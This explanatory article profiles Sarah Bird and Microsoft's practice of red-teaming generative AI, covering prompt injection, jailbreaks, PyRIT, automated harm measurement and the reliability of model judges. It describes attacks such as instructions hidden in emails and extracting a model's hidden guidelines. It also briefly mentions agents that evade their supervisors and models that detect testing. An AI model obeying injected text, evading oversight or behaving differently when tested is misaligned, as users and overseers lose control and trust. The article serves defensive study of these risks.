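# Sarah Bird on red-teaming generative AI at Microsoft

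## Who is Sarah Bird, and what does she mean by red-teaming?

Sarah Bird is a computer scientist and Microsoft's Chief Product Officer of Responsible AI. "Responsible AI" is the usual industry name for making AI systems trustworthy, and Bird takes it to include fairness, privacy, security and human oversight. Since February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, she has explained many times in public how the company tests such products. She repeatedly mentions red-teaming, in which people try, by hand or with programs, to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the failures.

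Generative AI, meaning systems that write text or produce images on request, needs red-teaming more than most earlier software did. An ordinary program accepts a fairly narrow range of inputs, many of which its makers can check, but people can type anything into a chatbot. Nobody can list in advance everything that may go wrong, so someone has to search for problems.

### Career

Bird studied computer engineering at the University of Texas and, at 19, was helping to design the processor of the Xbox 360 games console, according to *Meet the Woman in Charge of Responsible AI at Microsoft*, a profile in the university's alumni magazine (Kertscher, 2024). In *‘Evaluation is one of the most important tools’*, Mukherjee (2026) connects that job with her later one because it gave her practice in working out how a large system might fail. She then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University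 of California, Berkeley, where the Turing Award winner David Patterson was one of her supervisors.

Bird came to Microsoft in 2013, while still a doctoral student, according to *Bird's eye view*, an August 2023 interview in CTech. There she became one of the founding researchers of FATE, a group that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Published accounts differ slightly on the chronology. CTech dates FATE to 2016, while Mukherjee dates it to 2017. Microsoft's official biography, *Sarah Bird*, places her time in the AI ethics group at Facebook (now Meta) before she joined Microsoft, whereas CTech puts a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019, after she had already worked at Microsoft. CTech's order is more plausible, because she could hardly have helped found FATE if she had first joined Microsoft after leaving Facebook. The official biography presumably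 refers to her return.

After returning to Microsoft, she led the responsible-AI work on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, and then the cross-company team of experts assigned to develop the new Bing responsibly, according to her biography on the TWIML AI Podcast's *Sarah Bird* page. The new Bing ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that Microsoft had worked with for months before the model's public release (Microsoft, 2023). When the new Bing launched, Bird was Responsible AI Lead for Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. By August 2023, 85 people worked under her. Kertscher writes that by late 2024 she had been chief product officer for five years, which conflicts with her title at the Bing launch. The five years probably run from her return to Microsoft.

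She still holds the post. Microsoft's profile *Sarah Bird* listed the title in September 2026, and the AI Accelerator Institute used it in her listing for a conference talk on 29 October 2026.

### From war games to chatbots

In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024, Ray traces the term "red-teaming" to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies. Computer-security specialists borrowed the term a few decades ago for experts who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a real intruder does.

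AI companies have since broadened the term in different ways. In *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), the Frontier Model Forum noted a "lack of clarity" about what it covers. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, proposed defining it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

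Bird gave a plainer definition in September 2025 on the podcast Pioneers of AI, in an episode that Masters of Scale published as *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*. She said a red team "goes in and tries to break stuff" to see what it can get a system to do, and the company then uses that information to strengthen its defences. Her definition includes the repair, so someone who provokes a chatbot into an outrageous answer and posts the result online has done only half of what she describes. She added that a traditional security red team looked only for security vulnerabilities, while an AI red team must also watch for stereotyping, leaks of sensitive data and, more recently, information about chemical or biological weapons.

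In an earlier definition, quoted in Kertscher's profile, Bird has red-teamers look for both the worst and the most exciting things they can get the technology to do. The search for exciting things, which the later definition leaves out, makes red-teaming partly a survey of what a new model is good for. Security specialists would not normally understand the term that way. This approach suits the first weeks with an unfamiliar model better than the last check before a release.

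Bird told Pioneers of AI that she is "just horrible at red teaming" and that systems only ever give her "rainbows and kittens". She describes good red-teamers as creative experts who need no particular degree.

### The basic terms, with one example

In that interview, Bird gives the example of an assistant that should answer only coding questions. The developer builds it on a language model and writes a system message (Bird says "system prompt"), a set of standing instructions for the model. A user then enters text that gets the assistant to answer a question about, say, pancakes. This harms no one, but it is a prompt injection because text has made the assistant depart from its developer's instructions. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder enters database commands into a field meant for ordinary data.

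The text can also come from someone other than the user. If the assistant consults websites, an outsider can hide instructions in one of them, and a user who asked an innocent question may never see what went wrong. In Ho's article *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ken Archer, a product manager in responsible AI at Microsoft, explains that this works because language models process everything as a single stream of text and cannot distinguish the user's instructions from the material they are supposed to work on.

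Bird has used "jailbreak" in two ways. In the interview, she treated "prompt injection" as the more technical name for the same thing. Her March 2024 Microsoft blog post, *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, distinguishes a jailbreak, which the user types, from an indirect attack, which arrives through a website, an email or an uploaded document. This stricter usage is worth keeping because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but may well be the person whose data leaks in an indirect attack. A jailbreak, then, is a prompt injection that the user types to get past a system's safety limits. The pancake question doesn't meet this definition, since a rule about staying on topic is hardly a safety limit, but using the same kind of trick to extract hateful text would.

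One pancake recipe shows that the assistant can stray, but not how often. To find out, the developer might write and run 1,000 test conversations, and find 40 in which the assistant answers something other than a coding question. This is measurement, and the result, 4 per cent, is the defect rate. The developer might then rewrite the system message and add a filter that blocks off-topic requests. Each change is a mitigation, something that makes a failure rarer or less harmful. If the assistant fails in only five of the same 1,000 conversations on a second run, the defect rate has fallen to 0.5 per cent.

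That figure holds for those 1,000 conversations. A user with a trick unlike any of them may still succeed every time, and re-running the same tests won't reveal it. Red-teamers look for failures that nobody has thought to measure yet, which is why Microsoft describes red-team testing as "distinct from systematic measurement of risks" in its glossary for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

It is also why the company does not rely on any single mitigation. Bird calls this approach defence in depth, and in Ho's article she describes its layers: some mitigations go into the model, a safety system surrounds it, and the product's design lets users take an active part in using it safely. In the coding example, if the filter missed a request, the request would still go to a model trained to keep to its instructions.

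### Who attacks and who repairs

Bird does not run Microsoft's AI Red Team, though she can seem to because she often says "we" for the whole company. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team from cybersecurity experts in 2018 and was leading it when Ray wrote about it in 2024. The team is separate from the groups that build the technology. Microsoft says it had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025.

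Bird speaks for a different team. In Microsoft's *FYAI*, a question-and-answer piece from March 2025, she says it spots new risks, works out how to tackle them, and makes the solutions easy for others to apply. On Pioneers of AI, she gives the example of prompt injection. When the problem first appeared, her team had to settle what the risk was and how to define it. Then they built tests to find out where it occurred, and mitigations to reduce it. Part of the team did this with Microsoft's researchers, outside academics and the red-teamers. Others turned the results into tools that Microsoft's product groups and customers could use without an expert's help.

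The two teams meet at the start of a project. Bird says that when Microsoft obtains a new AI technology, the AI Red Team gets access before the people who want to build products with it, to allow as much time as possible to understand the risks and prepare the tests. What the red-teamers find then goes to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which, in Ray's account, evaluates how much of a threat it poses, and then to other specialists who deal with it.

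Bird estimates that Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year, and she says experts do not work hand in hand with each one. A group that adds a standard feature runs the required tests and puts in the mitigations itself, and her team may see the work only at a review before release. The red team's hundred-odd products can't be compared directly with those thousands of features, but the gap is wide enough to explain why Bird talks so much about tools. She says that if a specialist had to be present every time, "it's really not gonna work".

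The division was less clear when GPT-4 arrived. In October 2022 Microsoft assembled more than 20 experts from law, policy, engineering, research, security and responsible AI to probe the raw model, before the company had added any mitigations of its own. A second group of more than 50 then attacked Bing Chat in weekly rounds during its development. Both figures come from Microsoft's case study for the Frontier Model Forum, which doesn't name the groups' members. Elsewhere Microsoft says the Bing Chat effort took hundreds of hours. Because these groups drew on the whole company, "red-teaming" in Bing's case means something broader than the work of Siva Kumar's standing team. Bird led the experts responsible for the new Bing, so she was much closer to the red-teaming then than her current job description suggests. Microsoft has since announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities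 in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

### What she has said, and where

Bird made nearly all of her statements on red-teaming as a Microsoft executive, and several appeared in places that Microsoft owns or pays for. This is no reason to disbelieve them, but statements that agree with each other are not independent evidence when they share a source.

The first is her talk at the Bing launch on 7 February 2023. The source used here is Windows Central's *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog* (2023), which is fragmentary because a reporter typed it in the room. Bird described a new testing system built around simulated conversations and acknowledged that the model still made mistakes. In June she gave a keynote to software developers at QCon New York, *Building and Using Generative AI Responsibly* (2023), about the making of GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat. The Women in Tech Show's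 *Microsoft Build* (2023), a podcast episode that Microsoft sponsored, followed on 1 August. The CTech interview came out a week later and is the most searching of the early items, because the interviewer pressed her on Bing's errors. In it she said the technology "was not fully tested until it reached the users".

Her Azure post, which Microsoft published on 28 March 2024, is a product announcement under her name, so its claims for the new tools deserve the same caution as any advertisement's. On 1 July she discussed red-teaming and automated testing on the TWIML AI Podcast, in the episode *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird* (2024), which Microsoft again sponsored. The alumni profile appeared that October. In January 2025 Microsoft published Ho's feature *Making it easier for companies to build and ship AI people can trust*, which quotes Bird on layered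 defences and on customers who lack the tools to make their AI trustworthy. The article's description of the AI Red Team is Ho's and should not be attributed to Bird.

Bird gave her fullest account of red-teaming on *Pioneers of AI* in September 2025. The published transcript is machine-generated and lightly corrected, and it misspells PyRIT, Microsoft's program for automating parts of red-teaming, as "Pirate". On 4 December 2025 she spoke on stage with the journalist Ina Fried, and Axios reported the conversation in *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says* (2025).

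In 2026 her emphasis moved towards evaluation, the broader work of testing how a system behaves. She called evaluation "still one of the hardest problems" on the CAIO Connect podcast, as Mukherjee reported in June. The podcast was out by 10 March, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Responsible AI at Scale* (2026). Her team has also released ASSERT, an open-source tool that automates safety evaluations. The talk scheduled for 29 October was titled "From models to systems" and was about engineering production-ready AI applications.

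## Why does one team look for both security flaws and harmful content?

Bird's case for a broad red team rests on how AI systems fail. If ordinary software does its job and keeps intruders out, a security team has little else to look for. A chatbot can keep every intruder out and still produce an insulting stereotype, or give someone useful advice about a chemical weapon. In the Pioneers of AI interview that Masters of Scale published, Bird said there is "a much wider range of how a system can misbehave". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

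1. A traditional red team finds security vulnerabilities by trying to break a system.
2. An AI system can also fail through what it produces, even if nobody has broken in.
3. Trying to break the system will expose these failures too.
4. So an AI red team should use the same techniques to look for all of them.

An attacker's methods may not find every harmful failure in an AI system. Bird, following Microsoft's internal standard, divides unfairness into three types. A speech-to-text system may transcribe one accent better than another, a lending system may favour one group of applicants, and a chatbot may make stereotyping comments about women. A clever prompt can provoke the stereotyping comments, but finding the accent problem requires comparing error rates over many recordings. The argument for using one team therefore works best for harms that a single conversation can show.

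This reasoning also explains why somebody should look for both kinds of failure, but not why one team should. Two separate teams with the same habit of trying to break things could do it, and Microsoft began with two groups.

### How the groups merged

Siva Kumar's original team of cybersecurity experts looked mainly for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi, a senior program manager in Microsoft's AI ethics group Aether, was leading researchers from around the company in studying whether generative AI could do harm, either because someone meant it to or because of problems in the models that training and evaluation had missed. According to Ray, the groups soon decided they would be stronger together and joined forces. They then added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national-security specialist and others. By July 2024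 the members together spoke 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, which helped them notice threats and cultural meanings that an English speaker might miss.

Siva Kumar, not Bird, gave the best-known defence of the merger. He told Ray that security, responsible AI and AI safety are "different facets of the same coin", and that he wanted to see all of a system's risks together before it reaches a customer. That is a sensible administrative reason, but a manager could get the same complete picture by reading reports from two teams. A better reason is that a single weakness can lead to both security problems and harmful content.

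### One weakness, two kinds of harm

In January 2025 the AI Red Team explained its method in a white paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team describes every attack or failure under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The table shows two of the paper's examples under these headings.

| Heading | What it records | An email assistant | An image generator |
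|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email | A program that makes pictures from written requests |
| Actor | The person whom the red-teamer imitates | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Techniques | How the actor gets the result | Hiding instructions in an email | Asking for a scene with a secretary and a boss |
| Weakness | What makes the result possible | The model often fails to tell instructions from the text it is summarising | The model may fall back on stereotypes when a request leaves people's sex open |
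| Impact | The harm that follows | The user follows a bad link and loses data or installs malware | The pictures repeat a stereotype about who does which job |

The scammer in the email example wants a security breach, but hidden text could exploit the same weakness to make the assistant insult its user or put a false statement in the summary. If separate teams handled security and harmful content, one might block suspicious links while the other filtered insults, and neither might notice that the model was following instructions in a stranger's email. A single team is more likely to see this common cause.

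Some failures involve only security or only harmful content. The example of the secretary and the boss has nothing to do with security. The white paper also describes an AI video-processing service with an outdated component that exposed it to a well-known type of attack, and knowledge of stereotypes would not have helped with that. The technical case for a single team is strong for prompt injection but weaker for other failures.

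The image generator also shows that people can trigger a failure without meaning to. Security testers normally imagine someone who wants to cause damage, but the AI Red Team also imitates people who run into a failure by accident. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it unintentionally than when an attacker has worked to extract it, so imitating only attackers would miss the more serious case.

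By October 2024 the team had tested roughly 100 products in more than 80 operations. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45 per cent of the products were apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants. In 2021 the team had worked mainly on application security. A chart in the white paper shows its work shifting towards responsible-AI harms in later years, although the team still looked for stolen data and leaked credentials. The chart records what the testers looked for, so it doesn't show whether harmful content became more common.

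Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times as many as in 2024. That implies about 67 in 2024, which would leave surprisingly few of the white paper's 80-odd operations for the three years before. Either the work grew very suddenly or the company changed how it counts operations.

### Why harm is harder to measure than a breach

When a red-teamer finds a way to steal a password, a colleague can usually repeat the theft, explain it and judge how serious it is. This is harder with harmful content. The white paper's sixth lesson is that responsible-AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure, and the team gives several reasons. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that once produced something hateful may not do so again. Nobody understands how a large model works well enough to be sure why the prompt worked, or which other prompts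 would. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so testers need a detailed policy before they can score an answer.

Such disagreements can reverse a result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. They cite an experiment in which other researchers tried a jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models. With a simple rule-based judge, the attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64 and 36 per cent, so changing the judge changed which model appeared safer.

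Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they represent quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be invalid however many patients took part. They say the argument applies less well to red-teaming that only tries to produce examples of bad behaviour, since one example is enough to show that a failure can happen. The problem arises when someone asks how often it happens, or whether a product has more trouble with hateful text than with data theft.

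In its transparency report, Microsoft accepts at least part of this criticism, acknowledging "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics. The company also classifies security vulnerabilities and content problems in a single system with severity levels. This should help staff decide what to address first, but someone still has to judge whether a given joke is hateful.

### Has the word become too broad?

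Once red-teaming covers malware, stereotypes and weapons, a buyer may learn very little when a seller calls a product "red-teamed". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues raised the most thorough early form of this objection in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They studied six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, how to do it or what to report afterwards. In their view, offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

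Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming in all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they allow that companies may use it effectively in private. Their complaint is about what outsiders can learn from it. Developers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases, not including Bing Chat. Citing their Bing Chat material, Feffer and colleagues also observe that some early "red-teaming" was closer to open-ended experiment with a model's abilities than to a stress test. That fits Bird's earlier description of red-teamers looking for the most exciting things a model can do as well as the worst.

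Feffer and colleagues also separate risks that people define and judge differently, such as hate speech, from risks that practically everyone recognises, such as the release of private information. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. They think this is the wrong balance, because it shifts attention from output that is never acceptable to output that may be acceptable in some settings. A combined team with limited hours could make the same mistake. But their count covers published research, not Microsoft's operations, and disagreement about what counts as hate speech doesn't make it any less harmful to its targets.

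Later work suggests that the vagueness has persisted. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares collections of test prompts and finds that they rest on different ideas of harm. In AdvBench, harm means a violation of a model's own safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. Two companies could test against different collections and both truthfully advertise that they red-team their models. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) extends the charge of theatre by treating companies' talk of red-teaming as a way to acknowledge public worries while showing that somebody is already dealing with them.

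*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice is too narrow because it concentrates on technical vulnerabilities in models. This is compatible with the criticism that the term "red teaming" is too broad. A company can use a very broad word for a fairly narrow set of tests, and buyers should worry about that.

Microsoft's staff reply, in effect, by describing a more limited role for the team. In Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, compares it to an indicator light, with other people doing the full check and the repair. She also wants the field to adopt common terms from established cybersecurity frameworks, so that people stop describing the same threat in different ways. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft promises to work with the US government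 on more systematic and reproducible adversarial tests.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Microsoft treats red-teaming as a cure for everything. It is less useful to buyers, who still need to know which version the team attacked, what it looked for, how long it had and who did the work. Feffer and colleagues list similar questions for future exercises. Until sellers routinely answer them, the critics are right about the word "red-teaming", but that is no reason to have separate teams for security flaws and harmful content.

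### Who does the work?

A search this wide needs people a security team would not normally hire. Bird asks for no particular degree, and told Pioneers of AI that Microsoft would probably like to hear from anyone who is really good at breaking AI systems. Westerhoff studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale and later worked as a national-security consultant. The AI Summit's *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025) contrasts her training with a traditional cybersecurity career. She told Microsoft Research that neuroscience had been her way into the field, because attacks on chatbots involve a lot of social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people.

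Bird's open invitation seems slightly at odds with the merged team's recruitment of a linguist and other specialists. She probably means the people who get a system to misbehave, while specialists are needed to judge its output. A gifted amateur might persuade a chatbot to discuss a dangerous pathogen, but only a biologist could say whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon. Likewise, only someone who knows Telugu well will notice a veiled insult in it.

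No company can keep all of this expertise on its own staff. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) adds that members of in-house teams may be too alike, know too much about the system, and prefer the developer's categories of harm to those that users would name. In the year covered by its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

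On 27 July 2026, Siva Kumar, who heads Microsoft's internal red team, announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. EXTRA funds 18 university labs on six continents and includes a network of specialists who will join red-teaming where Microsoft's staff lack the language, regional knowledge or technical background. Siva Kumar calls outside expertise "essential" in many cases.

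The university gifts and the specialist network answer the criticism of in-house testing to different degrees. The gifts come without conditions, so the labs can study what they like, but they don't have to test Microsoft products. The sums may also be modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for the lab. If every lab got the same, the total would be $450,000. The specialist network will affect products more directly, provided its members can choose some of the harms they look for.

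NYU's Alignment Research Group, which has also joined the alliance, studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. This work is close to one of the AI Red Team's newer subjects, loss of control. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers for which the company sets capability thresholds, alongside weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy and harmful manipulation. The red team now explores such situations too, according to Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*. These situations extend Bird's argument beyond security and content. An AI agent that takes on an ordinary task and then evades the people supervising it has failed seriously, even if nobody has broken into the system and the agent has written nothing offensive.

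## How much of the testing can be automated?

Microsoft ships far more AI features than its red-teamers could attack by hand, so Bird wants programs to do part of the work. Programs can repeat an attack, vary it and score the results, while people discover new kinds of failure and decide what counts as a failure. The published evidence that programs can repeat and vary attacks is stronger than the evidence that they can score the results.

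### The system behind Bing Chat

At the Bing launch in February 2023, Bird asked how anyone could know that the chatbot's safeguards worked, and answered with an example. Early red-teaming had shown that OpenAI's new model could give much more sophisticated help than its predecessors to someone planning an attack, for instance on a school. Bird reasoned that a model familiar with such plans could also help to detect them, so her team used it in a testing loop:

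1. Red-teamers discover a kind of harm, such as help with planning an attack.
2. The model plays a hostile user and holds thousands of conversations with Bing.
3. The model labels the conversations, following guidelines originally written for expert linguists.
4. Engineers study the failures, change the system and run the test again.

The simulator needs no human only for the conversations themselves, although the reporter who live-blogged Microsoft's special AI event for Windows Central summed up the tool with the words "No human is needed".

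People wrote everything the model worked from. Microsoft explains in *The new Bing* (April 2023), its account of the safeguards, that its experts first built templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and the simulated user then acted them out. Staff also rewrote the linguists' guidelines for GPT-4 and kept revising them until the model's labels were in "significant agreement" with human labels. Microsoft gives no figure for that agreement.

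Engineers can run the loop again whenever they change the product, which is a great advantage, but the simulated user is a weakness. Soon after the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote on Twitter that the team did set the chatbot up to break itself, but that the chatbot was less creative than real users and "very nice by default".

### From one failure to a rate

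Hanna Wallach led the research on harmful content for Bing Chat. In *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a 2023 Microsoft Research podcast episode, she explained that the company needed more than red-teaming because engineers who go straight from a red-teamer's discovery to a fix can't tell whether the fix worked.

If a red-teamer gets a chatbot to demean one ethnic group, blocking that particular request could leave the chatbot just as likely to demean other groups. Wallach's team instead wrote questions with blanks in them. One asked how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person was a bad idea. Depending on the group and objection filled in, the question could test for contempt towards an ethnic group, contempt towards gay people or a stereotype about terrorism. Wallach compares the result to a survey that an AI system takes.

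The AI Red Team makes the same distinction in its white paper on testing 100 products. The third lesson in the paper is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, covers only harms that somebody has already defined. In one case from the paper, red-teamers connected a jailbroken model to speech software to test whether it could carry out a voice scam. Once they have described such a danger, other people can write tests for it, and a program can run those tests repeatedly.

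### How the 2023 framework works

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms in Generative AI* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, October 2023) describes this kind of measurement in detail. Bird and Wallach are among its 17 authors. The framework has three roles for language models, and one model can fill more than one of them.

First, a model simulates the user. Experts write a persona template, a set of instructions with blanks, that tells the model whom to imitate and what to bring up. The paper's sample template describes someone who has read about a topic and wants a search chatbot to explain more. Topics for the blank include a football schedule and a pickup truck. Templates for a particular harm would steer the conversation towards that harm.

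The model under test then replies as it would to a real person. The framework only needs to send text and receive text back, so testers can use the same templates on quite different products.

Finally, a labelling model reads the conversation. Experts give it a definition of the harm, some examples that they have already labelled, and a rule for what counts as a defect. It returns a score and a written reason. If the scores measure severity, the defect rate is

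DefectRate = |{x ∈ samples : x > threshold}| / |samples|

where the samples are the test conversations, x is a conversation's score and the vertical bars mean "the number of".

In an invented example, a company runs 200 conversations, scores each for violence from 1 to 10, and counts any score above a threshold of 6 as a defect. Nine conversations score 7 or more, so the defect rate is 9/200, or 4.5 per cent. Another 14 score exactly 6. If the company decides that a 6 is too violent and lowers the threshold to 5, the rate rises to 23/200, or 11.5 per cent, although the product has not changed. The arithmetic is easy to automate, but someone has to choose the threshold.

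Magooda and colleagues tried the framework on three unnamed models, with GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the labelling model. The three had similar defect rates for violent content, at 17.7, 17.5 and 17.1 per cent. They differed much more when the simulated user tried to extract a model's hidden guidelines. Model 1 revealed them in 79.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 51.5 and 53 per cent for the others. It also reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 17.9 per cent for each of the others.

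On this evidence, Magooda and colleagues suggest that Models 2 and 3 may suit real products better. That is reasonable overall, but a publisher might prefer Model 1, which leaked text from books half as often as the other two (2.75 per cent against 5.5). The paper also gives no sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the small differences on violent content are meaningful.

These percentages don't predict what real users will see. The templates are designed to lead conversations towards harmful content, so a rate of 17.7 per cent doesn't mean that one real conversation in six turns violent. Magooda and colleagues also warn that a 0 per cent defect rate means only that the system did not appear to fail any test in the current set, and that it may still cause the harm in the real world.

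### Is GPT-4 almost as good a judge as a person?

Two months before the paper appeared, Bird told CTech that GPT-4 "can label data almost at human level quality". Her example was hate speech. Microsoft's expert linguists had a 20-page guide to classifying it, and her team turned the guide into a prompt so that GPT-4 could score conversations without the linguists.

The paper's check of GPT-4's labelling used a different task, judging groundedness, which means whether the source supports the answer. People and GPT-4 each scored 266 examples from 1 (not grounded) to 5 (fully grounded). Their scores matched exactly in 60 per cent of cases, came within one point in 80.5 per cent and within two points in 93.6 per cent. In the other 17 or so examples, the scores differed by at least three points, so one was near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom.

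The apparent gap between 60 per cent and "almost at human level" isn't a fair measure of Bird's claim, because the 60 per cent is for groundedness rather than hate speech, and the guidelines were much cruder than a 20-page manual. They explain what a 5 and a 1 mean but cover the scores in between with a single description, so neither a person nor a model could know exactly when to choose 2 instead of 3. The guidelines probably caused some of the mismatches.

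Magooda and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not measure how often two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 did very well if two people would match in only 62 per cent of cases, but badly if they would match in 90 per cent. Some matches will also be due to chance, because two judges who both give most answers a 5 will often agree even if they read carelessly. The check therefore neither confirms nor refutes Bird's claim. She made that claim about hate speech, for which Microsoft's accounts from 2023 give no figures and describe the agreement only as "significant" and "acceptable".

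*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, another 2023 study, did compare people with each other, though again on a different task. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked human experts and GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. This is good support for the general idea that a model can stand in for a human judge. But choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer is hateful, and the study also found that the order and length of the answers could sway model judges.

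Later research has found faults that matter more for safety testing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that models tend to score their own writing higher than people do, which is a problem if a company uses the same model in its product and as the judge. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras and colleagues tested models that judge whether text is safe. Changing only the style of the text could increase the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points, and some judges missed every answer designed to deceive them. Unreliable judges can also mislead buyers who are comparing models. In the jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

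Bird's co-authors had anticipated some of this. They had seen GPT-4 justify a score by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist, and give the same conversation different scores on different runs. To deal with the inconsistent scores, they ran the labelling several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common score. This reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes the model makes every time.

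They also advise readers to treat the amount of harm the framework finds as a lower bound, because missing a harmful text is probably worse than flagging a harmless one. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the true amount is higher. If the judge flags many harmless conversations, the measured rate may well be too high.

Automated judging is most reliable when a team compares two versions of one product using the same tests and the same judge, since many of the judge's mistakes will affect both versions equally. Even then, a fix that makes the chatbot sound more polite could raise its score without making it safer, so someone needs to read a sample of the conversations.

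Magooda and colleagues worry that the simulated user may not talk like a real person, and in particular that it may miss the way some groups speak, so that the tests understate harm to them. The model under test may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this.

### Tools for people who are not red-teamers

Bing's testing system was for Microsoft's own use. Since then the company has released several tools that let other people run similar tests.

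The AI Red Team's own program, PyRIT, began in 2022 as a collection of one-off scripts, and Microsoft released it as open-source software in February 2024. A red-teamer chooses a system to attack and supplies starting prompts. A language model writes more of them, PyRIT sends them, and either a language model or a simpler classifier scores the replies. In a longer attack, PyRIT bases each new prompt on the previous score and continues until it reaches the red-teamer's goal.

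In one exercise on a Copilot, the team used PyRIT to generate several thousand prompts and score the replies in hours instead of weeks. That speed is impressive, but Microsoft doesn't say how many serious failures PyRIT found, or how many it missed that a person later caught. The company says PyRIT does not replace manual red-teaming and describes it as a way to find the "hot spots" that a professional should then explore.

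A model's answers vary, so a single refusal proves little, and repeating a request hundreds of times by hand is tedious. The white paper's fourth lesson is that automation can help red-teamers cover more of the possible risks. Repeated runs also let them estimate how likely a failure is, which blurs the line between red-teaming and measurement. A person who invents an attack and then uses PyRIT to run it 500 times and count the successes has moved from red-teaming to measurement.

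In March 2024 Microsoft announced automated safety evaluations for its Azure customers in a post under Bird's name. According to the post, many organisations lack the resources to stress-test their applications. Customers could supply test data or generate it from templates that Microsoft Research had developed. The service measured how easily the application could be jailbroken and how readily it produced violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm-related content, and it explained its scores in ordinary language. The arrangement is much the same as in the 2023 framework, with Microsoft supplying the expertise in advance.

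Microsoft then added PyRIT's attacks to the same service. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (4 April 2025) announced a tool that sends hostile prompts to a customer's application, evaluates the replies and reports an attack success rate. The announcement recommends that human experts analyse what the tool finds.

In a trial described on Microsoft's community blog, a developer ran the agent against one application with three models inside it. The attack success rate was 0 per cent with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 2 per cent with Llama 3.1 and 12.5 per cent with Hermes 3. But gpt-4o-mini ran on Azure, where a content filter caught many of the attacks, while the other two ran on separate software. The developer expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0 without the filter as well, but the trial couldn't confirm this. The scores describe the whole application, so they are more useful to its owner than to someone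 choosing a model.

In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to test AI agents, which use other software and take actions for their users. It can now check whether an agent leaks sensitive data, strays from its task or does something its owner has forbidden. The tool drafts the list of forbidden actions, but a person must confirm it before the test can run. A bank and a games company will have different rules about what an agent may do with money, so those rules can't be built into a general-purpose test.

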